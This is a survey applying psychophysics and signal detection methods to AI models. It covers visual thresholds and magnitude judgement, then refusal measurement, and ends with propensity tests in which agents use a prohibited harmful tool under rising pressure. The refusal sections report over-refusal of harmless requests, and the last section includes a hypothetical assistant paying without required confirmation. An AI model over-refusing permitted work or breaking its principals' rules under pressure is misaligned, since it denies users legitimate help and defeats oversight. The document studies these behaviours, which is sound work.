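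The comparison with people was less informative. The 24 participants saw each image for a twentieth of a second and completed five trials at a single level of each change. Their accuracy resembled the networks' in only two of 11 experiments. But testing one level can't locate a human threshold, and in the harder task people chose among three options instead of 1,000.

Two years later, Leibo and colleagues gave an eye test to UNREAL, an agent that learns to play games from rewards. The agent had to report the direction of the gap in a ring as the ring got smaller. A person who saw the screen at the agent's resolution, 84 by 84 pixels, could read smaller rings than the agent could, so the number of pixels doesn't determine an agent's acuity.

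The agent nevertheless matched the person at detecting Glass patterns, in which pairs of dots line up to suggest circles. Both reached 75% correct at about the same level of added noise, and neither could reliably detect patterns that paired white dots with black ones. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the agent made up for its poorer acuity by combining information from many pairs of dots. If so, the two had similar thresholds despite a difference at an earlier stage of processing.

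UNREAL also learned to point at large targets sooner than at small ones. When a large object offered half the reward of a smaller one, the agent tended to choose the large one. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, which adds up the learning signal across the whole image, so large objects change the network more. They then gave the agent a simple fovea, which keeps more pixels from the centre of the view than from the edges. Its scores improved on all eight "laser tag" games they tested, where players usually look straight at their targets. The fovea made targets both larger and more detailed, so it is unclear which change helped. All the human data came from one experienced observer, who was also an author.

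### Contrast sensitivity in multimodal models

People can see patterns of medium fineness at lower contrasts than very coarse or very fine ones. Vision scientists measure fineness as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. They plot sensitivity, which is one divided by the threshold contrast, against spatial frequency. The human curve peaks at a few cycles per degree.

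Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the contrast sensitivity curve in eight open models that accept images and text. They showed the models filtered noise at 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8 and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" For each frequency and each of 25 wordings, they fitted a Weibull curve to the share of "yes" answers and took the contrast at which it reached 50% as the threshold.

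No model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. Correlations with that curve ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but the smaller model also tied for the largest error in absolute sensitivity.

Answers also depended on the wording, most strongly in the InternVL2.5 models and least in LLaVA-1.5. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report how consistent the answers were across wordings, but not how far the thresholds moved, so it's unclear whether a new wording would change a threshold by 10% or tenfold. Some of the wordings differ in meaning. For a picture of filtered noise, the correct answer might be "yes" to "Is there a noise on the image?" and "no" to "Is there a motif on the image?", whatever its contrast. Averaging over the 25 wordings combines these differences in meaning with differences in how well the model sees.

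The fitted curve has no guess rate, so it fixes the rate of "yes" responses to a blank image at zero. The stimuli included images with zero contrast, but the paper reports no false-alarm rates for them. Those rates matter because, in signal detection terms, a model responds "yes" half the time when the average evidence from a pattern equals its criterion, so a 50% threshold in a yes/no task is the model's criterion expressed in units of contrast.

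Suppose evidence increases with contrast at the same steady rate in two models, but one answers "yes" to 31% of blank images and the other to 2.3%. Their criteria are 0.5 and 2 standard deviations above the average evidence from a blank image. The second model's threshold is four times as high, although the two are equally sensitive.

The shape of a model's contrast sensitivity curve is more trustworthy than its height. A blank image is the same whatever frequency is being tested, so a model given the same prompt wording throughout has one false-alarm rate for the whole curve. If evidence grows in proportion to contrast at every frequency, a change in criterion multiplies all the thresholds by the same factor and doesn't change the curve's shape.

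The researchers also tested how well two InternVL3 models recognised objects in photographs after adding noise or removing detail in one band of frequencies at a time, while keeping the total change in the pixels constant. Each model's accuracy fell most when the changes were in the band where its measured sensitivity was highest. A general readiness to say "yes" wouldn't produce that match. Similar results from the other six models would make this evidence much stronger, especially as some of their sensitivity curves had no clear peak.

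### The smallest difference a model reports

A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer can detect. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 20 models and 12 people, using 489,065 altered images. Each model compared an original image with increasingly distorted versions and answered whether it noticed a difference. The threshold was the first distortion level at which the model answered "yes" for that level and the next two, with explanations that agreed with its answers. The table gives average thresholds on scales that go up to 50.

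| Observer | Blur | Brightness | Contrast | Noise | Small mask added | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.2 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 19.7 | 15.6 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 1.9 | 19.8 | 22.8 | 16.3 | 22.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.4 | 41.0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 47.5 | 9.0 |

The best models came close to people on blur and camera angle but needed much larger changes in brightness and contrast. GPT-4o had a lower threshold than people for JPEG compression, at 41 compared with 53 on a scale of 100. These are all 2024 and early 2025 models, so the gaps may have narrowed since.

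The human participants found the smallest distortion at which they could see the image flicker, whereas the models received two images and answered a question about them. Flicker may make a small change easier to spot, which would exaggerate the human advantage.

Several of the smaller models' thresholds also reflect how the models wrote their answers more than what they could see. In the DeepSeek-VL2 family and some small Qwen2-VL and LLaVA models, more than 80% of responses were invalid, often because they lacked the required explanation. The procedure counted these responses as failures to notice the difference, which raised the thresholds.

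Random "yes" answers have the opposite effect. Suppose a model ignored the images, said "yes" to half of all pairs at random and always gave a matching explanation. Its first run of three "yes" answers would start at about level 12 on average, a better contrast threshold than any of the 20 real models achieved.

In a pilot experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B said "yes" to 75% of contrast changes that were too small for people to see. It may have detected them, or it may say "yes" to almost any pair. Results for pairs of identical images would have shown which, but Chen and colleagues report none.

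They also found that naming the type of distortion in the question lowered the four tested models' thresholds by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding (visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient). Naming the distortion could improve detection, as the researchers suggest, but it could also make the models more likely to answer "yes" whether or not the distortion is present. Comparing false-alarm rates for the two versions of the question would distinguish between these explanations.

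### Distances between internal features

Some researchers compare a network's numerical outputs instead of asking it questions. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, studied 45 image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. They gave each encoder two images, such as a plain gray field and the same field with a faint pattern, and measured the angle between the two lists. If an encoder resembled human vision, patterns at the human threshold would all produce about the same angle, whatever their frequency, and stronger patterns would produce larger angles.

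None of the encoders followed the human curve for detecting patterns on a plain background. They did better on masking, where one pattern makes another harder to see. The features of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP changed much as human thresholds do. Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs contain plenty of overlapping patterns but few barely visible ones on plain backgrounds, so encoders learn only about the overlapping ones.

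These tests measure the angle between features, which is not a behavioural threshold. The encoders have no internal noise, so in principle a decision rule could detect a pattern from any angle above zero. The angle at which a pattern is detected depends on how the rest of the system uses the features, which the tests leave out. The researchers also tried several measures of distance and kept the one that best matched the human data, which makes the agreement look stronger than it would with a measure chosen in advance.

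Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, which are often larger than human thresholds, so the researchers had to modify the encoders to accept stimuli with values in between. A deployed model that is given ordinary files would never receive some of the faintest patterns, however sensitive its encoder is.

Feature distances can still help explain a behavioural result. In the encoders that Chen and colleagues examined, an image with a level-10 contrast distortion had features slightly closer to the original's than an image with a level-5 distortion did. A model built on such an encoder could easily give irregular answers as the distortion grows. An experimenter still has to collect the model's answers to find its threshold.

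### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

A threshold can also mark the boundary between two categories. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 300 pictures between a duck and a rabbit. They guided the generator with a blend of duck and rabbit text descriptions. The stimulus level was the rabbit's share of the blend, which ranged from 30% to 70%. Another setting, the guidance scale, controlled how strongly the blend shaped the picture. They then fitted response curves to the choices of 19 people and the outputs of eight image classifiers.

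At a middle guidance setting, people were equally likely to choose either animal when the rabbit's share was 48%. The classifiers reached that point at 40% to 46%, so they called more of the ambiguous pictures rabbits than people did. At all six guidance settings, people's balance point was closer to 50% than any classifier's. In a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, people were again less biased than the classifiers, but by a smaller margin.

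The 50% blend is the midpoint between two lists of numbers in the generator's text encoder. The resulting picture is not necessarily half duck, so the blend is not a neutral standard. Comparing people with classifiers doesn't require the picture to be half duck, but the comparison does depend on how the researchers obtained a choice from each classifier.

The classifiers have only two duck labels, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", and three for rabbits and hares. Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities within each animal and ignored all other labels. If a cartoonish duck looked more like a goose than a merganser, the classifier could assign probability to a label they ignored, which might explain some of the apparent preference for rabbits. Trying other sets of bird labels would test this.

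Most classifiers also had steeper curves than people. At the highest guidance setting, the slope was 6.8 for people and between 8.5 and 9.0 for seven of the eight classifiers. To simulate 19 participants, the researchers repeatedly drew a random answer for each image from the classifier's probabilities. If they had always taken the more probable animal, the curves would usually have been even steeper, with no change in the classifier. The difference in slope is therefore weak evidence that classifiers are more sensitive than people.

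### Weber's law and numbers

If language models followed Weber's law, their accuracy at comparing two numbers would depend on the ratio between the numbers. Earlier studies disagreed about how these models represent numbers internally. Some found logarithmic spacing, some linear spacing, and others a separate circular code for each digit.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, examined the activations and choices of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the later half of each model's layers, the distance between the activations for two numbers depended mainly on their ratio, as a logarithmic scale predicts. Linear spacing never fitted better than logarithmic spacing. The number of digits also had an effect, but a smaller one. Cacioli argues that this resolves part of the disagreement, because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over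 short stretches, so a linear method can still read numbers from it accurately.

The models' choices followed Weber's law less consistently. Each model had to pick which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", represented the larger quantity. Cacioli used each model's accuracy at different ratios to estimate its Weber fraction, the relative difference it needs to tell two quantities apart.

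| Model | Correct choices | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

The fractions for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but their intervals are too wide to show a match. Llama's curve also differs from a typical human one. Llama was right 75% of the time when the quantities differed by only 5%, but only 89% of the time when one was three times the other. Errors on such an easy comparison look more like lapses, or trouble with the wording, than an imprecise sense of number. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio.

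Accuracy can rise with the ratio under different mechanisms, so a curve similar to the human one doesn't show that a model judges quantities as people do. People who judge quantities at a glance rely on an approximate sense. Qwen gave its answers with near certainty, which suggests that it was converting the expressions into exact numbers.

In one experiment, Mistral failed to compare pairs of numbers written in digits, probably because of the test's format. It scored exactly 50% because it favoured one answer position. Cacioli interprets this as the model's inability to use its internal representation of numbers, but in another experiment in the same paper, both Llama and Mistral compared digits with more than 97% accuracy.

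Llama and Mistral also scored at chance when they compared durations or distances, although their activations for these were logarithmically spaced too. The test mixed units, so a model might have to compare a year with 200 days, and the models may simply have failed to convert the units. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if the activations for equal amounts in different units were dissimilar. They were, but Cacioli did not repeat the test.

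Changing the activations gives better evidence that internal spacing isn't the same as behaviour. Cacioli shifted them along a direction that tracked magnitude and measured the effect on Llama's choices. At an early layer, this moved the choices about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. At the layer with the clearest logarithmic spacing, the ratio was only 1.2. The spacing alone doesn't show that Llama uses magnitude at that layer, though it might do so in a way that a shift along a single direction can't reveal.

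### Combining text and images

Suppose the payment assistant reads an amount in an email and again in a blurry photograph of the invoice. If the two disagree, it should rely more on the source that is usually more accurate. When the two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, with variances *T* for text and *I* for the image, the combination with the smallest error gives the text a weight of

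*I* / (*T* + *I*)

If typical errors are $10 for the email and $30 for the photograph, the variances are 100 and 900, and the email should get 90% of the weight. Earlier experiments found that people combine sight and touch in roughly this way.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models on four tasks. Three could use text, images or both: finding a marker's position on a line, estimating the ratio of two lines' lengths, and estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. In the fourth, the models estimated how long a conversation lasted from its transcript.

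GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect at the path task with text alone and much worse with images alone. When given both, it should have relied almost entirely on the text, but it gave the image too much weight. An accuracy score for the text version would not have revealed this weakness. GPT-5 Mini was also the only model whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off, and they attribute its near-perfect text score to reasoning. Its problem may therefore be reconciling a calculation with a visual impression, which is different from averaging two noisy impressions.

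Llama-4 Maverick did better than the weighting formula, which gives the best fixed weights under simple assumptions about the errors. A model can do better than the formula by combining the sources in more flexible ways. This result doesn't show that the model perceives magnitudes better than people do, because the researchers did not test how people combined the sources.

Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios leaned towards the middle of the range, as people's often do. An observer that sensibly combines uncertain measurements with past experience would show this pattern, but so would one that simply favours middling answers. Ma and colleagues therefore tested whether the pull towards the middle grew when they blurred the images or gave the model a longer record of earlier trials, as it should in an observer that takes uncertainty into account.

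More accurate models generally changed in the expected direction more often. But the score counts only the direction of each change, and treats no change as a success. One of the five manipulations also told the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a shift in that condition could come from following that instruction. The responses to blur are better evidence that the models adjust for uncertainty without being told to. On the line-ratio task, many of them gave the image less weight when it was blurred.

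### Confidence in simple visual decisions

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's confidence reflects the strength of its evidence or only a preference for one answer. They measured confidence as the difference between the model's logits (its scores before conversion to probabilities) for the two answers. In three tasks, the model judged which of two patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was round.

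If confidence reflects evidence, then as the difference between two circles grows and the task gets easier, confidence should rise for correct answers and fall for errors. It should fall for errors because, when the difference is large, only an unlucky combination of details can push the evidence to the wrong side, and the evidence will usually end up just past the decision boundary.

In people and animals, sensory noise provides the necessary variation in responses to the same stimulus. A model gives identical scores to identical images, so Kumaran and colleagues made many images at each difficulty level, with different random noise and slightly different positions. In all three tasks, Qwen2.5 7B showed the predicted pattern, with confidence rising with stimulus strength on correct trials and falling on errors. In the contrast task, the slopes were +8.08 on correct trials and −1.11 on errors.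 Confidence also predicted which answers were right among images of the same nominal difficulty.

This rules out a confidence score that merely follows the difficulty level set by the experimenter. It doesn't show that the model's uncertainty works like a person's, because the variation came from the images. Random noise can make one picture harder than another at the same nominal level, and people might find the same pictures hard. Testing people on the same images would show how much of the variation comes from the images and how much from the model.

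In the size task, Qwen's scores tracked the difference in size between the two circles well, but its answers were biased against "below". When the circles were equal, the fitted curve put its rate of choosing that answer at about 12.5%, so it switched answers at the wrong size difference.

Three models that answered directly and one that reasoned first showed the predicted pattern in the visual tasks and in a memory task. When models could decline to answer, they withheld mostly low-confidence answers, and accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. On complex visual reasoning questions, confidence still predicted which answers were right, but the full pattern disappeared. These questions have no agreed scale of evidence like a difference in contrast or size, so it isn't clear whether the models' confidence works differently there or the experimenters' measure of difficulty is too crude to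 reveal the pattern.

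## Measuring when models refuse

Harm has no agreed scale, so most studies of refusal sort requests into harmful and harmless and treat refusal as a detection task, with harmful requests as the signal. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm.

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and its refusal rate on harmful requests rises from 80% to 95%. If it refuses 5% of harmless requests both before and after, d' has risen from 2.5 to 3.3, so the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If its refusal rate on harmless requests has instead risen from 5% to 20%, d' is still 2.5 and c has moved from +0.40 to −0.40, so the model has only become more cautious. The refusal rate on harmful requests is 95% in both cases, so it can't show which change occurred.

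### System prompts mostly move the criterion

A system prompt is a developer's standing instruction to a model, which the model receives before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how such prompts affect refusal in 13 models. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, each with a different priority:

- answering directly
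- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- following higher-ranking instructions
- ignoring instructions inside quoted text
- offering safe help
- treating harmful text as material to classify or summarise

Each kind of prompt had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named the priority, an explicit one also stated when it applied, and the clearest added what to do in doubtful cases. With three wordings of each, there were 72 prompts. Ten open models received the same 850 requests under every prompt. The 600 harmful requests came from the benchmarks HarmBench and XSTest, and the 250 harmless ones, which sound alarming, came from XSTest.

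The table gives the effect of each factor as partial eta squared, which is the share of variation the factor explains after excluding the variation that the other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The average c was 0.30 for prompts that prioritised refusing and 0.55 for prompts that prioritised answering, and all 13 models had a lower c when refusing was prioritised. At the average d' of about 2.4, a c of 0.30 corresponds to refusing 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, and a c of 0.55 to refusing 74% and 4%. Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for the clearest, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

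The kind of prompt had some effect on d', which was 2.46 for answering prompts and 2.25 for evidence prompts. The criterion, c, differed by 0.25, which on a common scale is more than twice the 0.21 change in d', because c is half the sum of two z-values and d' is their full difference. The models' greater reluctance to refuse under answering prompts could explain part of the change in d' if harmful requests vary more than harmless ones, which Gupta and Tanwisuth's formula doesn't allow for.

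The results for individual frontier models are much weaker evidence. To save money, the researchers scored GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. Eight of the 28 requests shared by all the models were harmful, so one request could change the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The published d' values of 4.08 for Gemini and 2.88 for Claude therefore don't support a ranking. The main finding doesn't depend on these three models. Among the ten open models, the kind of prompt had an effect of 0.063 on d' and 0.360 on c.

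The scoring is also weak because one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged every response under three versions of its instructions, and the three judgments could share the same mistakes. A human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses. The labels correctly identified 18 of the 21 responses that the rater considered refusals, but they also marked six responses as refusals that the rater considered safe help. If a system prompt produces more responses of this kind, scoring errors could look like a shift in criterion.

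Other changes can also move the criterion. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that an irrelevant addition to the input clearly shifted the criterion in 17 of 22 settings, towards more refusal in 10 and less in 7. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same analysis to agents that should decline some tasks. It found that a new generation of DeepSeek acted more readily than its predecessor, with almost the same d'.

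### Comparing models and changing one model

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models on four benchmarks. They measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model refuses, and harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests it answers harmfully. The two rates were nearly uncorrelated across models (r = −0.03). The table gives four examples from OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless requests look unsafe.

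| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

This result is compatible with a trade-off within each model. If a model's sensitivity stays fixed, making it readier to refuse reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal. Models also differ in sensitivity, and a more sensitive model can make fewer errors of both kinds, as Qwen does compared with Airavata. Across a group of models, differences in criterion push the two error rates in opposite directions while differences in sensitivity push them in the same direction, so the two effects can cancel out.

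The cancellation in this audit depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation recalculated from the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.4. This figure is imprecise because there are so few models, but it suggests that the remaining models that make fewer errors of one kind tend to make more of the other.

Unreliable scoring can also weaken a correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. The judges' estimates of over-refusal correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance correlated at 0.356. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harmful compliance was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other.

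Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models decline to answer questions when the documents they receive are defective. False and missed refusals had a much stronger correlation across models on this task (−0.78), so differences in criterion probably explain more of the variation. Neither correlation shows what happens when one model's criterion changes.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along 11 directions. They derived the directions from requests that a model might decline for different reasons, such as hate speech, missing information or inability to do the task. Stronger steering along any of these directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. At the main strength they report, Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of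 each kind.

The researchers balanced the test set so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Its d' was therefore zero, and steering had no sensitivity to reduce. The experiment shows that both refusal rates rise together, but not that a model with good sensitivity would keep it under steering. The steering experiments on FLIPACT are better evidence that it would, because d' started above zero and barely changed.

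### Refusal at graded levels of harm

Finding where refusal begins requires sorting requests into more than two groups. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Models refused 0.3% of the time at level 3, which Gondil calls borderline, and 57% of the time at level 4, "likely harmful".

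The 50% point therefore lies between levels 3 and 4, but the set has no requests between those levels to locate it more precisely. The levels only rank the requests by severity. The level 5 requests came from an existing benchmark, so they may also differ from the others in wording.

Gondil also argues that models are rarely undecided, because at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But each request had only three wordings, with one response to each, so its refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Almost no requests could fall between 40% and 60%. The number of requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others is more informative. It was 32 to 38 out of 300 for the two Claude models and 75 for GPT-5.2, compared with about 225 if every response had an even chance of being a refusal.

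Exact repeats support the idea that most requests get a consistent response. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took harmless requests that six models had refused once and sent each four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the requests got mixed results when Jordan counted only responses on which two judges agreed. The most permissive scoring rule raised these shares to 22% to 35%. A gradual rise in the average refusal rate could therefore hide abrupt changes from one request to the next.

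### Can models predict their own refusals?

Gondil mainly tested whether models know when they will refuse. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation. In this analysis, an actual refusal is the signal and a predicted refusal is the positive response.

| Model | d' | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
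| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama's predictions separated its refusals from its answers about as well as Claude's did, but it predicted refusal too readily. Its d' and c imply that it predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it later answered. These values measure how well a model predicts its own refusals, not whether it refuses the right requests.

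Claude Sonnet 4 made wrong predictions for 21% of level 4 requests and 9% of level 3 requests. Predictions are harder at level 4 because refusals and answers are both common there. Confidence ratings can help identify doubtful predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Only 76.3% of Llama's highest-rated predictions were correct, so a developer would need to check a model's confidence ratings before relying on them.

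### Other graded designs

RefusalBench varies the quality of the evidence rather than the harmfulness of the request. Muhamed and colleagues took questions that models could answer from the supplied documents and introduced defects, such as contradictions or missing facts, at three intensities. A model should still answer at low intensity but refuse at medium and high intensity. Refusal rates rose with intensity in the version that uses single passages and short answers.

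In that version, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those rates give a d' of at most about 1.5 and a c of about −1, so much of its low miss rate came from a bias toward refusing. It gave the right reason for refusing only 54% of the time. d' for refusal doesn't measure this ability to identify the defect, which is separate from the ability to detect that something is wrong.

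The three intensities are also only ranks, because each has its own set of instructions for altering the text. Three levels are too few to fit a full response curve.

Some models' refusal rates never reach the 50% threshold. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that OLMo-3's refusal rates at four increasing severity levels were 0%, 17%, 0% and 17%. Any fitted threshold would therefore lie outside the tested range.

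*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that refusal rose steadily with steering strength, a numerical scale, in eight models. Adding a refusal-related direction to a model's activations raised refusal, subtracting it lowered refusal, and halving the strength always reduced the effect. Strength was measured in units of each model's own average shift along that direction, so a threshold of one unit can represent different changes in different models. It also doesn't correspond to any amount of harm in a request.

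None of these designs yields a true threshold for harm on a defensible scale. The Rasch scale in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation is closer to a measured scale, but it ranks harmless requests by how often reference models refuse them, not by how harmful they are.

A developer could get a meaningful threshold by studying one narrow kind of request. For example, a user might ask a model to write a script that sends the same advertisement to 10, 1,000 or 100,000 people who haven't signed up for it. Recipients can be counted, and their number can change while the rest of the wording stays the same. The threshold would describe when the model refuses to help with unsolicited mail, but would not predict when it refuses questions about weapons.

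### Harm has more than one dimension

Even the two-category analysis assumes that requests differ along a single dimension of evidence for refusing. But topic and vocabulary can matter as much as the likely harm. Llama-2, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 9% overall. A single criterion averages over these differences, so a developer should also report results by topic.

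The choice of benchmark matters for the same reason. Jais-7B refused 3% of harmless requests on OR-Bench and 31% on ToxiGen, so its criterion would look very different on the two.

Refusal can also be the wrong response to a serious risk. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (*Risk and Refusal*, 2026) studied how eight models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts. These people need support, and most are not asking for harmful instructions, so counting a refusal as a hit would score a safety failure as a success. Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21% to 28% of the disclosures, depending on the dataset.

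In some models, these refusals appeared to involve the same internal direction as refusals of ordinary harmful requests. But suppressing that direction didn't reliably make the responses safer, and sometimes made them riskier. Guidance written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky responses. For these conversations, response quality is a better measure than whether the model refused.

### Refusal has more than two outcomes

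Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted responses into six categories, including clarification and safe help, but counted only explicit refusals as positive responses when calculating d'. They therefore scored a safe alternative to a harmful request as a miss, the same as compliance. Prompts that encourage safe alternatives could lower d' without making the model less safe.

Al Hasan and Biswas avoid this problem by separating safe from unsafe compliance. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests may answer some of the other 40% safely, so its harmful compliance could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

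How partial refusals are counted can also change which model scores higher. Gondil's main analysis counted them as refusals. Counting only full refusals changed the accuracy of self-predictions by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models but hardly changed it for Llama. This reversed the order of Llama and GPT-5.2, with Llama scoring 79.7% and GPT-5.2 scoring 56.8%.

A response's opening words also don't reliably show whether the model refused. Jordan found that software searching for standard refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while judges put it at 20.9%. The rates differed because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the software gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. *BioDisclose* (2026) instead grades how much technical information a response reveals, whether or not it starts with a refusal. A study of refusal should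 report its results under both strict and lenient definitions, along with the rate of harmful answers.

### When a filter refuses before the model does

A provider may use a separate filter that blocks a request before or during the model's answer. Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six models and used the status information in the replies to separate these blocks from refusals written by the model. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked 794 prompts and the model refused 790. The benchmarks label 517 of the blocked prompts harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input blocks, so a comparison of total refusal rates would partly reflect differences between filters.

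The filter accounted for about 74% of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. Combining Jordan's rates for OR-Bench-Hard with those for HarmBench gives separate estimates for the filter, the model and the whole system.

| | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 34.6% | 17.4% | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| Model, on prompts that passed the filter | 91.3% | 7.5% | 2.8 | 0.0 |
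| Whole system | 94.3% | 23.6% | 2.3 | −0.4 |

The whole system is more cautious than the model alone and separates these prompts less well. This doesn't prove that removing the filter would improve the system's sensitivity, because nobody observed how the model would have handled the blocked prompts. The filter may also target particular dangers that these general benchmarks rarely include.

Studies differ in how they score responses blocked by a filter. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts them as refusals, while Gupta and Tanwisuth exclude empty blocked responses from their scores. If a filter mostly blocks obviously harmful requests, excluding the blocked responses removes easy hits and can make the model look less sensitive. BioDisclose counts blocked responses as revealing nothing, but also reports how often blocks occur and repeats the analysis without them.

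Even a few empty responses can affect a quality score. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 returned empty refusals in 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mainly about psychiatric medication and patient care. Claude Fable 5 did so in three different conversations, all about neurodegeneration. The main analysis graded these refusals as ordinary responses, and they scored near or below zero.

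A developer should include requests blocked by the filter when measuring what users experience. If the aim is to measure how training changed the model, the developer should analyse the model's written responses separately and report how many requests the filter blocked. The test date matters in both cases because a provider can change the filter without changing the model's name.

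## Measuring what triggers misconduct, and whether models notice a test

Many safety tests put an agent in a tempting situation and report whether it ever breaks a rule. The payment assistant's user also needs to know how much temptation it takes to make the assistant break one. Suppose the user has told the assistant never to send more than $1,000 without confirmation. A $1,500 invoice is due tonight, and the user isn't answering. The developer varies the penalty for late payment from $1 to $10,000 and records whether the assistant pays without confirmation. The penalty at which it does so on half of the trials is its threshold for breaking this rule.

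Such a test measures propensity, or how readily a model does something it can do. Deadlines, threats and conflicting goals can also push an agent towards misconduct, but they are harder to vary in measured steps than a penalty in dollars.

### Pressure that builds up during a conversation

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) put 12 models under steadily rising pressure in simulated workplaces. Each model had a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions prohibited the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, which the instructions attributed to a system outside the model's control. The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, such as warnings about a shrinking deadline or growing losses. The model had up to 12 turns at each level of pressure, and the run ended when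 the model used the harmful tool or had received every message.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model used the harmful tool.

| Model | Before any message | By the last message | Average level at first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1.1 |
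| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 2.5 |

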